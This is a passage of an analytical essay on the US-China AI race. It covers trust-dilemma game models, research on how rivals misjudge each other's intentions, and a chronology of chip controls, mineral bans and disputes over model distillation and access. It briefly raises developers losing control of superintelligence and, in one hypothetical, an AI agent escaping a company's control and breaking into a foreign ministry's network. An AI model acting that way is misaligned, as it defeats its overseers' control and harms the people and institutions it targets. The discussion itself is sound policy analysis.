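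The history fits Kot's theory, but it is only one case, and Kot warns that the result may not carry over to other countries. Distinguishability mattered here because the two countries distrusted each other and traded heavily in technology. Friendly countries would not need it, and rivals that traded little would have less trade to restrict.

The effect of the blurring of China's economy is also hard to separate from that of other changes. In the same years, American officials came to see China as a more serious military rival, and they might have tightened controls even if Chinese companies had been easy to classify. The Entity List does not settle this, because Kot uses the growing number of listings both to measure how restrictive American policy became and as a sign of how widespread officials thought the problem was. Individual listings can also have other motives. When the government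 listed the telecommunications company Huawei in 2019, it first justified the decision mainly by citing violations of sanctions on Iran, and pressure in trade talks also played a part. The thesis explains well how American officials reasoned about Chinese companies, but gives weaker evidence that this reasoning caused the controls.

### The same tests applied to the United States

The thesis examines how Americans see China, but a Chinese official could apply the same tests to the United States.

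The American programme also mixes civilian and military work, which makes its intent hard to judge. The Defense Department has a unit that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, and AI companies that once turned down defence work increasingly accept it. Kot cites scholarship that finds public and private institutions more deeply mixed in American defence innovation than in China's. Chinese strategists have treated the American system as both a threat and a model since the late 1990s.

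The United States does better on state-business relations. Large American companies usually answer to private shareholders, have no party committees and can take the government to court. Still, the chip controls showed that Washington can tell a private company which customers to refuse. Americans would fairly say that blocking a sale is very different from seizing a product for the army, but that might not reassure a Chinese official wondering what Washington could demand in a crisis.

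American integration grew over decades, starting when the government recruited scientists from universities and industry in the Second World War, while China has pursued integration through a named national strategy. The name makes the Chinese version easier to cite, and US officials cited it in the October 2023 update to the chip controls. But a published strategy is not evidence that a country's sectors are more integrated in practice. Kot did not test whether Chinese policy responds to changes in the American system, so the theory has support from only one side of the rivalry.

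### How ambiguity alone can start a race

A simple model shows how much damage ambiguity can do. Two governments each decide whether to restrain their AI programmes or race for military advantage. The table shows what each outcome is worth to one of them, called the observer.

| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer restrains** | 4 | 0 |
| **Observer races** | 3 | 2 |

The observer would most like both sides to show restraint, but restraint is a mistake if the rival races. If p is the probability that the rival shows restraint, restraint is worth 4p on average and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), which equals 2 + p. Restraint is worth at least as much as racing only if p is at least 2/3.

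Suppose first that security seekers always show restraint and expanders always race. The observer thinks there is a 70% chance the rival is a security seeker. Restraint is then worth 2.8 and racing 2.7, so the observer chooses restraint by a narrow margin.

Now the rival builds a large new computing cluster. The cluster might be for commerce, so building it does not yet count as racing. The observer thinks that 60% of security seekers would build one, and 90% of expanders. Out of 100 such rivals, 42 of the 70 security seekers would build, and so would 27 of the 30 expanders. So 42 of the 69 builders are security seekers, and the observer's trust falls to about 61%. That is below 2/3, so the observer races, even though it still thinks the rival is probably a security seeker.

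The observer has reasoned correctly. Its trust would have risen, to about 90%, only if it had seen no cluster. But a rival that wanted the cluster for commerce could have reassured the observer only by giving up the business, and it may not have known that anyone was drawing conclusions from the construction.

If both types were equally likely to build the cluster, building it would show nothing about motive, and trust would stay at 70%. Building does harm in this example because it fits both motives but fits expansion slightly better, and trust was only just high enough to begin with.

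A second observer starts with the same 70% trust but thinks only 30% of security seekers would build the cluster, perhaps because it does not see why a peaceful country would need one. Its trust falls to about 44%. If the correct figure is 60%, the second observer has made a mistake that will be hard to undo. To bring the first observer back to restraint, the rival would have to do something that security seekers are about 1.3 times as likely to do as expanders. To bring the second back, it would have to do something they are about 2.6 times as likely to do.

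The observer is a security seeker, so its decision to race also contradicts the assumption that security seekers always show restraint. A rival that still believes this assumption will conclude that the observer is an expander, and will race too. Each then gets a payoff of 2 when it could have had 4, and each can cite the other's behaviour as proof that it had to defend itself.

### Trust dilemma or prisoner's dilemma

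These payoffs have the same structure as Jervis's Stag Hunt, sometimes called a trust dilemma. Each side wants to hold back if it expects the other to do the same. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so even complete trust would not stop them from racing.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks, would be a trust dilemma. Advocates of racing usually assume that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and care above all about survival. Katzke and Futerman accept these assumptions for the sake of argument and argue that, if they are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the country in front.

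A rival might go to war to prevent such an advantage. If the project survived, its developers might lose control of a system that could, by assumption, defeat any army. They would also have little time to learn how to control it, because a decisive advantage probably requires progress too fast for other countries to catch up or interfere. If the developers did keep control, the few people in charge could dominate their own country. In the United States, this might end the democracy that the project was supposed to protect.

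The result changes if the model includes the danger of losing control of the AI. Suppose this danger lowers the value of racing alone from 3 to 2 and of both racing from 2 to 1. Racing is now worth 1 + p, and restraint pays if p is at least 1/3. Both observers, with 61% and 44% trust after seeing the cluster, would keep restraining. Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs favour restraint more strongly: 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a joint race and 0 for restraining alone. With those numbers, a one-in-nine chance that the rival restrains would be enough.

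The outcome also depends on how a country fares if it restrains while its rival races, since it too would suffer if the rival lost control. If that risk lowers the value of restraining alone from 0 to −1, the threshold becomes 1/2, and the second observer races after all. Katzke and Futerman consider a rival's decisive advantage as bad as losing control, which would justify leaving the value at 0. A government that thinks it could live under a dominant rival, but not survive an uncontrolled superintelligence, would have less reason to restrain alone than the model suggests with the value at 0.

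Katzke and Futerman also think governments could recognise a superintelligence project. They agree that limits on AI in general are unlikely to work, for the reasons Vaynman and Volpe give. But a superintelligence project would need the largest data centres, and nothing in the economy would depend on it until it succeeded. They acknowledge that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make such a project harder to spot. A more immediate problem is that commercial companies want the largest data centres too, so satellite images of an enormous site can't show whether its owner will stop at a profitable product.

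Leaders may not accept these payoffs. For those who doubt that they would lose control, the original payoffs still apply and the threshold is 2/3. Those who expect a decisive prize might value racing alone at 5, more than joint restraint. They are in a prisoner's dilemma and will race however much they trust the rival. Fear of defeat can have nearly the same effect. A leader who shares Bessent's fear of a Chinese lead might value restraining alone at −4 in the original model, and would then need to be at least 86% confident that the rival would show restraint before doing the same.

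An example in *The Manhattan Trap* shows how a government that takes the danger of superintelligence seriously could still race to build it. In the example, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. It also sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back. That would lead to either a loss of control or Chinese dominance, two outcomes the United States considers equally bad. Racing carries the smaller risk, so the United States races unless it can get the chance of China building superintelligence below 10%.

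One government's fear of losing control of AI may not be enough to prevent a race. A government that sees a trust dilemma but believes its rival sees a prisoner's dilemma will expect the rival to race, and will race as well.

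## How people misjudge a rival's intentions

Real observers often judge less accurately than the first observer in the cluster example, which drew the right conclusion from what it saw. Many of their mistakes make a rival look more hostile than it is. In 1961 the American psychologist Urie Bronfenbrenner, who spoke conversational Russian, reported from his visit to the Soviet Union that the distorted Soviet picture of the United States closely resembled the American picture of the Soviet Union. He called this a mirror image and warned that it could become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

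*Perceiving a Competitor* (Abbe, 2026), a monograph for the US Army War College, finds that the United States and China each describe the other's actions as expansionist, escalatory and exploitative. Both descriptions could be true if both countries want to expand, but several common errors of judgement could also lead two countries that want only security to see each other this way.

### Character and circumstance

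People tend to explain other people's actions by character and their own by circumstances. They know what pressures they face themselves, but they mostly see only what others do. In one experiment that Abbe describes, Americans knew that a speaker was paid to argue for a position and still assumed that the speaker believed it. Psychologists call this the correspondence bias, or the fundamental attribution error.

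Suppose a Chinese executive praises the Communist Party's plans for military AI, while an American executive tells a Senate committee that only faster data-centre construction can stop China. Each may be speaking out of self-interest, since the Chinese executive needs the party's goodwill and the American needs building permits. A foreign listener who overlooks those incentives will assume that both executives believe what they say.

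The second observer in the cluster example may have made this mistake by underestimating how many security seekers in the rival's position would build a cluster.

A related mistake is to assume that everyone in an organisation has the same motive. After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the occupation authority purged senior members of the Baath Party because it thought they were true believers in Saddam Hussein. Abbe writes that the purge made a stable transition much harder. Americans could make the same mistake about Chinese soldiers, some of whom join the Communist Party mainly to get promoted.

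Explaining behaviour by character is sometimes right. Abbe notes that when people are free to choose, their actions often reflect what they want. An observer who always looked for extenuating circumstances would have found some for Hitler, and could have misjudged his intentions as a result.

### Motives that seem obvious from the inside

Jervis describes a double failure of empathy that begins when a government assumes its rival can see its peaceful motives. In October 1950, as United Nations forces advanced through North Korea, Secretary of State Acheson was convinced that the Chinese had no reason to feel threatened. China entered the war that month.

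The assumption can do more damage than the uncertainty it replaces. Suppose an observer again starts with 70% trust and learns that its rival has begun a military AI programme. If 60% of security seekers would start one because they were unsure of the observer's intentions, and 90% of expanders would start one anyway, trust should fall to about 61%. But an observer that thinks its own good intentions are plain will suppose that a security seeker has nothing to fear. If it therefore thinks only 10% of security seekers would start such a programme, its trust falls to about 21%. (The figures are illustrative.)

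Experiments show that people find it hard to set aside what they know. In a 2007 study by Shali Wu and Boaz Keysar, a "director" told participants which objects to move around a grid. Participants could see some objects that the director could not, so they had to ignore those objects to follow the instructions. About 65% of the American participants at some point moved the wrong object or had to ask which one the director meant. Only one Chinese participant did, and only once. A later study with a similar task found much the same biases in British and Taiwanese adults, so the cultural difference may depend on the details of the task.

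People find it harder to set aside what they know about their own side's motives than what they know about objects in a grid. For example, an American official may know that the government ordered a new model to find weaknesses in American power stations before intruders do, while Chinese officials see only that the model is good at finding weaknesses in power stations.

### A divided rival seen as a single planner

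Jervis argued in his 1976 book that people see other governments as more centralised, planned and coordinated than they are. Officials see the disagreements inside their own government, but they usually see only the results of disagreements inside a foreign one.

A government that sees only a rival's decision may mistake it for a settled national aim, when different advisers could have led to another decision. Tyler Jost, Kertzer and colleagues (2024), in *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making*, studied 2,685 deliberations between US presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Aggressive decisions became more likely as hawks, who favour force and firmness, came to dominate the discussion, even after the researchers allowed for the president's own views.

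Suppose a Chinese province subsidises a data centre to create jobs, a state bank lends to a chip maker to meet a lending target, and the army orders target-recognition software. An American analyst who reads about all three in one week may mistake them for a single plan for military dominance. A Chinese analyst may likewise see a coordinated campaign of containment if the US Commerce Department tightens a chip rule, a senator proposes a ban on Chinese models, and an American company leaves China to save on legal costs.

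Rivals do sometimes act on a plan. China made military-civil fusion a national strategy, and the October 2022 chip controls were deliberate US policy. But it is a mistake to assume that everything else a country does is part of the plan.

People also tend to see accidents as deliberate, a tendency psychologists call intentionality bias. AI may cause more accidents that people misread this way. If a company lost control of an AI agent during a test and the agent broke into a foreign ministry's network, the ministry would see an intrusion from a rival country and have little reason to believe the company's explanation.

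### Old images and new evidence

Officials interpret new reports about a rival based on what they already believe about it. Jervis did not think this was irrational in itself, because nobody can make sense of a report without some prior beliefs. An observer with good reason to distrust a rival should be more suspicious of an ambiguous act than an observer who has no such reason. But the observer makes an error if they then count their own suspicious interpretation as further evidence against the rival.

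Suppose two analysts receive the same four reports about a rival's AI programme, and each report is equally likely whether the rival is an expander or a security seeker. The reports should not change either analyst's mind. But each analyst reads every report as mild support for the view he already leans towards, treating it as 1.5 times as likely if that view is true as if the other is. The analyst who began 60% sure that the rival was an expander ends up 88% sure, while the one who began 40% sure ends up 12% sure, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 76.

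Analysts' first view of a rival matters a great deal, and they often have to form it in a hurry. Abbe describes a "need for closure", a desire to settle on an answer and not reopen it, which grows when people are tired or short of time. Deciding as a group may not help. *Diplomacy by Committee* (Carly Wayne, Kertzer and colleagues, 2025) found that groups initially judged an adversary to be more resolute than individuals did, and then changed their minds less when they received new information.

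A long-held image of a rival can also make its concessions look worthless. Reactive devaluation is the tendency to think less of an offer because an opponent made it. If China proposed joint safety tests of powerful models, American officials might conclude that the tests must favour China. If the United States made the same proposal, Chinese officials might see it as espionage.

### Do the errors favour hawks?

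In a 2007 essay, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon listed biases that psychologists had found over some forty years, and were surprised that every one favoured hawks. A leader who overrates a rival's hostility, undervalues its offers and gambles to avoid a certain loss will find hawkish advisers more persuasive. Kahneman and Renshon did not claim that hawks are always wrong, and they cited the British doves of the 1930s as an example of doves who were wrong.

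Levy's objection that a theory about individuals may not explain what a cabinet does applies here too. Kertzer, Marcus Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making*, tested it in three large group experiments on reactive devaluation, intentionality bias and risk-taking when facing losses. Groups were just as prone to these biases as individuals. Neither putting a leader in charge nor letting members decide as equals reduced the biases much, and diverse groups were about as biased as uniform ones. The experiments did not reproduce a real government, with its intelligence agencies and institutional memory, but they make it harder to assume that group discussion will correct individual members' errors.

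Quick decisions may also favour hawks. In *Shooting from the Hip*, Brian Rathbun, Caleb Pomeroy and Kertzer argue that quick, intuitive thinking leads people to the deterrence model, while careful thought more often leads to diplomacy. Their evidence includes an experiment with participants under time pressure and an analysis of Cold War texts from American foreign-policy elites.

Some suspicion may still be a sensible precaution. Abbe points out that mistaking a hostile group for a friendly one can do far more harm than the opposite mistake, which may be why people in many cultures are wary of outsiders. That argument assumes that wariness itself does little harm. But in a trust dilemma over dangerous technology, wrongly treating a security seeker as an expander can start the race both sides wanted to avoid.

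### Seeing it from the other side

If people make these errors because they don't see the rival's point of view, the obvious remedy is to have them consider it. Kertzer, Ryan Brutger and Kai Quek tested this in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using 2016 data from parallel survey experiments in China and the United States. They gave respondents two conflict scenarios, one set in the South China Sea and one in Hawaii, and asked some of them to consider the other side's perceptions first.

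In the experiment, both Chinese and American respondents attributed their own country's actions to defensive motives and the other's to offensive ones. The pattern was stronger in China, where respondents took a much more negative view of American intentions than Americans took of Chinese ones. At most one public can be right about which country was acting defensively and which offensively. The experiment cannot show whether either was right, so it is good evidence that both publics see their own country as the defender, but weaker evidence that both misread the other.

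Considering the other side's view made Americans more willing to answer a conciliatory step with one of their own, but it made Chinese respondents more inclined to escalate in response, because they took the step as a sign of weakness.

The result makes sense if perspective taking mostly draws on what people already believe. People who imagine a rival's point of view will give it the fear or ambition they already thought it had. Suppose Washington relaxed its chip controls and a Chinese official tried hard to see the decision from the American point of view. The official might conclude that Washington wanted to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips, and advise against buying them.

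The Chinese results also complicate Abbe's account of culture. Studies she reviews suggest that East Asian observers pay more attention to circumstances than Americans do. Chinese newspaper reports of murders, for example, focused more on the killer's situation and less on personality than American reports did. If that habit carried over to foreign policy, Chinese respondents should have seen more defensive motives in American behaviour, but they saw fewer. Perhaps people explain a stranger's behaviour differently from a national rival's. The cultural difference may also be smaller than it once seemed, since a 2024 comparison of Americans and Chinese on 12 cognitive tasks found very few differences.

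Other experiments with perspective taking have mixed results too:

- In a Chinese study, perspective taking led participants to send more money to a partner when the situation was cooperative, and less when it was competitive.
- In a simulated arms race with Canadian participants, pairs in which both sides took the other's perspective reached more peaceful outcomes and larger joint gains. Pairs with more empathy, in the sense of concern for the other person, had fewer peaceful outcomes.
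- A review of many studies found that perspective taking generally helps the person who does it, but produces joint benefits only when both parties see the task as collaborative.
- The Journal of Politics Blog's *Perspective Taking Through Partisan Eyes* describes experiments by Casler and Groves on nearly 5,000 Americans. They found that perspective taking could increase support for international cooperation, but only among people with particular party leanings.

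The evidence from China and the United States is also partly disputed. *Patriotism or Pressure?* (2025), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, reanalyses surveys and perspective-taking experiments from the two countries and concludes that perspective taking reduces support for escalation. If respondents react in opposite ways, the average will depend on how an analyst combines their responses, which may explain some of the disagreement. The preprint also concludes that nationalism predicts support for escalation more consistently, especially among people who already think the other side is hostile.

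*How Intractable is Security Dilemma Thinking?* (Bell and Quek, 2025) tested whether reminders could reduce the threat that people see. Parallel experiments in early 2020 and mid-2023 prompted Americans and Chinese to think about one of four things: the difference between offensive and defensive weapons, the economic ties between the two countries, nuclear weapons, or the fact that the security dilemma affects both sides. None readily reduced the threat that respondents saw. This suggests that explaining the security dilemma to people will not be enough to get them out of it. But a short survey prompt is a weak treatment compared with years of diplomacy, so the results do not show that these perceptions cannot change.

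### Trying harder without getting it right

People can sincerely try to understand a rival and still misjudge them. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, measured how often this happens without any deception. She surveyed 839 Americans about either climate change or illegal immigration. Half rated how far nine kinds of harm, from bodily injury to loss of status, explained their own concern. The other half guessed how people who worried about the issue would answer.

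Because people who feel threatened give many different answers, Landau-Wells mapped the range of their answers and counted a guess as accurate if it fell within that range. She then compared the guesses with 500 sets of random answers.

Overall, the participants did better than chance, but only because of those who shared the belief that the issue was dangerous. Sharing it raised the odds of an accurate guess by two to three times, and common party loyalty or ideology did not explain the difference. Those who did not share the belief often did worse than random guessing at landing within the accurate range, but their misses were closer to it than random misses. This suggests that they were trying but had the wrong idea of what worried people think.

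Landau-Wells also asked some participants to think about the worried people's emotions first, because some scholars recommend this as a way to understand what another person is thinking. Doing so did not significantly improve their guesses about the threats.

This finding weakens the hope that empathy can resolve the security dilemma, because the two sides disagree about what is dangerous. An American official who thinks the chip controls threaten only the Chinese army may struggle to guess why a civilian in Beijing fears them. However, the study covered only two issues and only Americans, who were not one another's military rivals. It also tested single guesses by members of the public, whereas a government has specialists who can check their guesses against years of evidence.

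Specialists can misjudge even their own country's public. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer, Joshua Busby and colleagues, 2026) compared surveys of 4,852 American foreign-policy elites and 13,687 members of the public between 2004 and 2024. The elites consistently thought the public was more isolationist than it was, mostly because they relied on stereotypes.

Thinking about what they have in common with a rival may help people judge it a little more accurately. In a study that Abbe cites, American and British students overestimated how strongly Chinese students held collectivist values. American adults made better estimates if researchers first prompted them to think about what they had in common with a Chinese student. In another study, Americans generally thought that Chinese citizens wanted to escalate military activity in the South China Sea, while they themselves preferred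 to reduce it. Those who felt more similar to Chinese people were more likely to think that Chinese citizens shared their preference. Assuming shared preferences would improve accuracy only if the preferences really were similar, and the habit would be dangerous for someone facing an expansionist rival.

### The sense of power and the urge to strike first

Pomeroy argues in *The Damocles Delusion* (2025) that feeling their state is powerful makes people see threats as larger, even though a powerful state can protect itself better. In his account, a sense of power leads people to rely on gut feeling, mental shortcuts and prior beliefs, which tend to exaggerate danger. His evidence includes survey experiments in the United States and China, one of them about nuclear proliferation, and a reanalysis of a 2020 survey of Russian elites.

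In *Hawks Become Us*, which draws on five surveys in the United States, China and Russia, Pomeroy connects a sense of national power to more aggressive views on foreign policy. People who felt more strongly that their state was the more powerful one put more faith in force and deterrence.

If this applies to AI, a bigger lead might not make American officials feel safer, and China might not relax as it caught up. None of the studies was about AI, though, and feeling powerful is different from being powerful. Pomeroy's findings also seem to conflict with those of Kertzer, Brutger and Quek, who found the most negative view of the rival in China, which was then clearly the weaker country. Both could be true if feeling powerful makes people within each country see more threat, while other things, such as history, explain the gap between countries.

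People can also attack out of fear rather than for gain. In a 2017 experiment, 127 American adults watched real CNN interviews in which experts described economic ties between the United States and China in more positive or more negative terms. They then played a game in which they could strike first at Chinese and Japanese opponents. Those who had seen the positive version made fewer pre-emptive strikes against Chinese opponents. The negative version increased anger about China's rise, and strikes increased with that anger. The researchers concluded that the strikes were mainly defensive.

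The sample was small, and a move in a game has none of the consequences of an attack. Still, the experiment shows how an observer could misread a first strike. The target would see an unprovoked attack and could reasonably conclude that the attacker was an expander. The results are also more hopeful than Bell and Quek's, because a news interview about economic ties changed behaviour, while their survey prompt about such ties did not readily change perceptions. The two studies measured different things, so it is hard to say whether the message or the test explains the difference.

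### What Americans and Chinese say about each other

Surveys show that mistrust is common in both China and the United States, but they provide less evidence of the motives each side sees in the other. Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026), in *Threat and Opportunity*, report that 73% of Chinese respondents regarded the United States as a threat to China's national security. Those respondents were most concerned about Taiwan and international trade. The researchers questioned 1,428 people in a preliminary survey in summer 2025 and 2,506 in a full survey that ended on 1 January 2026. The Chicago Council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, based on a survey conducted with the Carter Center, also reports that few Chinese see the United States as a friend.

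American opinion of China soured after the 2016 experiment, so Abbe suggests that Americans might now respond to a conciliatory step more like the Chinese respondents did then. Opinion has recently warmed a little. Abbe cites Pew Research Center surveys in which the share of Americans with a favourable view of China rose from 14% in 2023 to 27% in 2026. But 71% still had an unfavourable view, and 60% saw China as a competitor. The share calling China an enemy peaked at 42% in 2024.

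People can see a country as a threat without believing that it wants to expand. A Chinese respondent might believe that the United States acts out of fear and still feel threatened by what it does. To find out whether each side sees itself as the defender and mistakes the other for an expansionist power, a survey would have to ask people why they think the other side acts as it does.

*Surveying the Experts*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), comes nearer to this, although it covers trade, not AI. It asked experts what had motivated China's approach to trade and tariff talks with the United States in 2025. About 27% called it primarily offensive, fewer than 10% called it mainly defensive, and about 65% said it was both. If specialists mostly think that a government wants both protection and advantage, other surveys that make them choose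 one will overstate their disagreement about its motives.

Public opinion may be a better guide to officials' views than critics assume. Kertzer (2022), in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior*, compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on both political elites and the public, and concluded that political scientists overstate how differently the two groups make decisions. But officials who work on AI know things that the public does not, and they have careers and agencies to protect.

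No one seems to have published a survey of officials in both countries on what they think the other's AI programme is for. Carnegie Endowment (2015) surveyed elites and the public in both countries on a wide range of security issues and found substantial gaps in how each side saw the other's basic traits, but that was years before the chip controls. In the same survey, people who thought their own country was exceptional did not necessarily think badly of the other, so national pride alone may not explain the suspicion.

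Officials might not answer candidly about their own motives. A survey could still ask each group to guess what the other fears most about its AI programme, then compare the guesses with the other group's answers, as Landau-Wells did with climate change and immigration.

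## The dispute between the United States and China over chips, minerals and models

Surveys offer little evidence of why the two governments act as they do, but there is a long public record of what they have done since October 2022. If the rivalry is a spiral between two governments seeking security, each should mostly be reacting to the other, and restraint by one should calm the other. A government seeking expansion would keep pressing even when its rival took no new action. The record contains examples of both patterns, along with several steps driven more by domestic politics and business.

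### Chip controls and their loopholes

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes American export rules, issued the October 2022 chip controls. A year later it extended them with two more rules, including *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). BIS said the rules restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips "critical for military advantage". The concern about military use has some basis. At least seven university laboratories that support China's armed forces have tried to obtain advanced chips from Nvidia, the leading American supplier, according to The Straits Times' *Five ways the US and China clash over AI* (2026).

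The 2022 rule covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia made versions for China that exchanged data more slowly, so it could sell them legally. BIS restricted those versions too in 2023. According to *Cum a avut acces China la cipurile Nvidia pentru inteligența artificială*, a history of the controls on the Romanian site Ziare.com, BIS also extended the restrictions to companies headquartered in China that operate abroad.

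American officials could say that the new rule changed nothing important, because it restored the controls' original purpose of keeping the strongest chips out of China, which the redesigned chips had defeated. A Chinese company that had ordered those chips would have said that the United States had taken away something the law allowed. The two sides start from different baselines, the purpose of the controls for the Americans and their wording for the Chinese, and they have had much the same argument over later extensions.

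China responded cautiously at first. It complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and from August 2023 it required licences to export gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. On 2 December 2024 BIS added 140 entities to the Entity List and published two more rules. These were meant to further impair China's ability to make advanced chips with military uses, according to *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The next day China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. Most observers saw the ban as retaliation, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

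### The autumn of 2025

On 29 September 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the affiliates rule. Until then, a company on the Entity List could often keep buying American technology through a legally separate subsidiary. The rule extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed entities. BIS said it was closing a loophole, according to Mondaq's *U.S.-China Trade Truce Extended Two Months* (2026). The rule could also reach thousands of Chinese companies that were not on the list themselves.

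China had imposed controls on seven rare earths, metals used in magnets for products from electric motors to missiles, in April 2025, after President Trump announced tariffs on most of the world. On 9 October it widened them and added controls on industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*. Foreign companies would need a Chinese licence even for some goods made outside China, if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. The commerce ministry said that foreign organisations had been passing Chinese rare earths to military users, which is nearly the same reason BIS gives for the chip controls.

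Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff the following day. He wrote that the Chinese move had surprised him because relations had been very good for six months. American officials accused China of breaking the understanding the two governments had reached earlier in the year. On 12 October the Chinese commerce ministry replied that the United States had undermined the understanding first by adding restrictions, including the affiliates rule, within weeks of trade talks in Madrid.

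Trump's account starts on 9 October with an unprovoked Chinese attack on American industry, while Beijing's starts on 29 September at the latest, so that the rare-earth controls are a reply to the affiliates rule. Trump's surprise looks like the double failure of empathy that Jervis described, because someone who saw the rule as routine enforcement would not expect China to respond.

On 30 October Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed a truce in Busan, South Korea. The United States suspended the affiliates rule for a year, and China suspended its new rare-earth controls.

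Under the spiral model, mutual restraint should help, and for a while it did. But each government stopped doing something harmful to get the other to stop too, rather than to reassure it. China also learned that a threat to American factories could make Washington shelve an export rule. A supporter of the deterrence model could cite the same truce as proof that firmness works. The exchange also gave each side a reason to doubt the other's stated security motive, since a government would presumably be reluctant to trade away a rule it needed.

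### An offer that did not reassure

At the end of 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a chip now two generations behind Nvidia's best. Nvidia may sell it only to vetted companies, and the US government takes a 25% cut, according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had argued that restrictions were handing the Chinese market to rivals such as Huawei. Trump accepted his argument over the objections of parts of his government, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Between December 2025 and May 2026 his administration authorised sales of nearly 900,000 advanced chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD to Chinese companies, according to a House of Representatives committee cited in the Ziare.com history.

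Chinese officials had been discouraging purchases of American chips for months before the change, which a frightened rival might have welcomed. In July 2025 the internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, a weaker chip made for China. In September the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China.

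Reactive devaluation, the tendency to discount an offer because of who makes it, doesn't fully explain why Chinese officials discouraged purchases of American chips. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said on television that the plan was to sell China enough chips to get its developers "addicted" to American technology. His statement supported any suspicion in Beijing that the sales were meant to keep China dependent. Discouraging purchases also guaranteed customers for Chinese chip makers, so the policy would have made commercial sense even without that suspicion.

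Chinese companies still bought American chips when they could. Nvidia sold them $2.4 billion worth of H200s and related products in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. On 17 November, its interim chief executive said the shipments had stopped. The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval* notes that she did not explain why. The reason could have been pressure from Washington, discouragement from Beijing or a business decision, so an official in either capital who blamed the other government might well be wrong.

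### Copied models and rented chips

In 2026 the dispute spread to what the models can do and how Chinese companies built theirs. One accusation concerns distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a very large number of questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This can save much of the cost of working out how to get those answers.

In September 2026 three American agencies, including the National Security Agency and the FBI, accused six Chinese companies of distilling leading American models on an industrial scale. The six included DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba. ExecutiveGov's *DHS Orders Federal Agencies to Remove DeepSeek Products* (2026) adds that the agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. China's government called the accusations unfounded.

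Companies routinely use distillation on their own models, so the two governments disagree about when it is allowed as well as about the facts. American companies spent heavily to build these capabilities and regard copying them as theft, while a developer who paid for a model's answers might feel entitled to learn from them. The Straits Times points out that any compromise would need an agreed definition of improper distillation and a way to gather and confirm evidence.

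A government can also know what companies are doing without having ordered it. American officials who overlook that difference will see a state campaign where there may be only six companies trying to save money. American AI companies also have a commercial interest in the charge, because they gain if customers distrust their Chinese competitors. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that US authorities "accepted and amplified" reports from the industry.

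After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model that almost matched the leading American ones, a White House official accused the company of illegally obtaining Nvidia chips and using them remotely through Thailand. China's government rejected the claim, and Moonshot had not responded when The Straits Times reported the dispute.

The Indian Express reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of leading Chinese models. The patterns suggest that the developers trained the models on Blackwell chips, a newer Nvidia generation that the United States does not allow into China. But the patterns presumably cannot show where the chips were. A company could have used smuggled chips in China or rented chips in a foreign data centre, which appeared to be legal at the time.

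### Closing off the strongest models

By the summer of 2026, US officials were using export controls to decide whether American models would be available to the public, only to approved users, or to nobody. MacCarthy calls this a de facto licensing regime. Officials were acting at least partly on a suspicion that people in China would use advanced American models to attack US critical infrastructure.

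The Chinese government was also moving towards keeping the country's most capable models closed and limiting them to approved users, although Chinese companies usually publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and run them. MacCarthy says that Chinese leaders had the matching fear that the United States could use such models against Chinese networks. China had specifically expressed concern that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos could be used as a weapon against it.

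Closing powerful models may make both governments safer because fewer people could misuse them, but the governments will also know less about each other. American researchers can download an open Chinese model and test what it does, but they will have to guess what a closed one does, and Chinese researchers will have the same problem with closed American models. Meserole expected export controls to reduce what the two governments know about each other too.

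Each government has also acted against the other country's models at home. Chinese authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models and said that security flaws in them allowed American surveillance. The US Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, along with other companies' tools built on its models. According to IBTimes UK's *US Orders DeepSeek Off Government Systems* (2026), the department acted because users' prompts could end up in China, where the law gives the state extensive access to companies' systems, and because the models might contain malware. China's foreign ministry replied that it opposes "the over-generalization of national security", according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek AI tools banned from US government agency systems*.

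Few acts are more defensive than keeping certain software off one's own government's computers. The US order banning DeepSeek from government systems took no chips or knowledge from China, but it came amid other measures. The Straits Times' *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* reports that the State Department had told embassies around the world to publicise the dangers of Chinese models, and that the communications regulator was about to vote on barring Chinese laboratories from testing electronics for the American market. A Chinese official who saw these measures together might conclude that Washington wanted Chinese technology out of every market it could influence.

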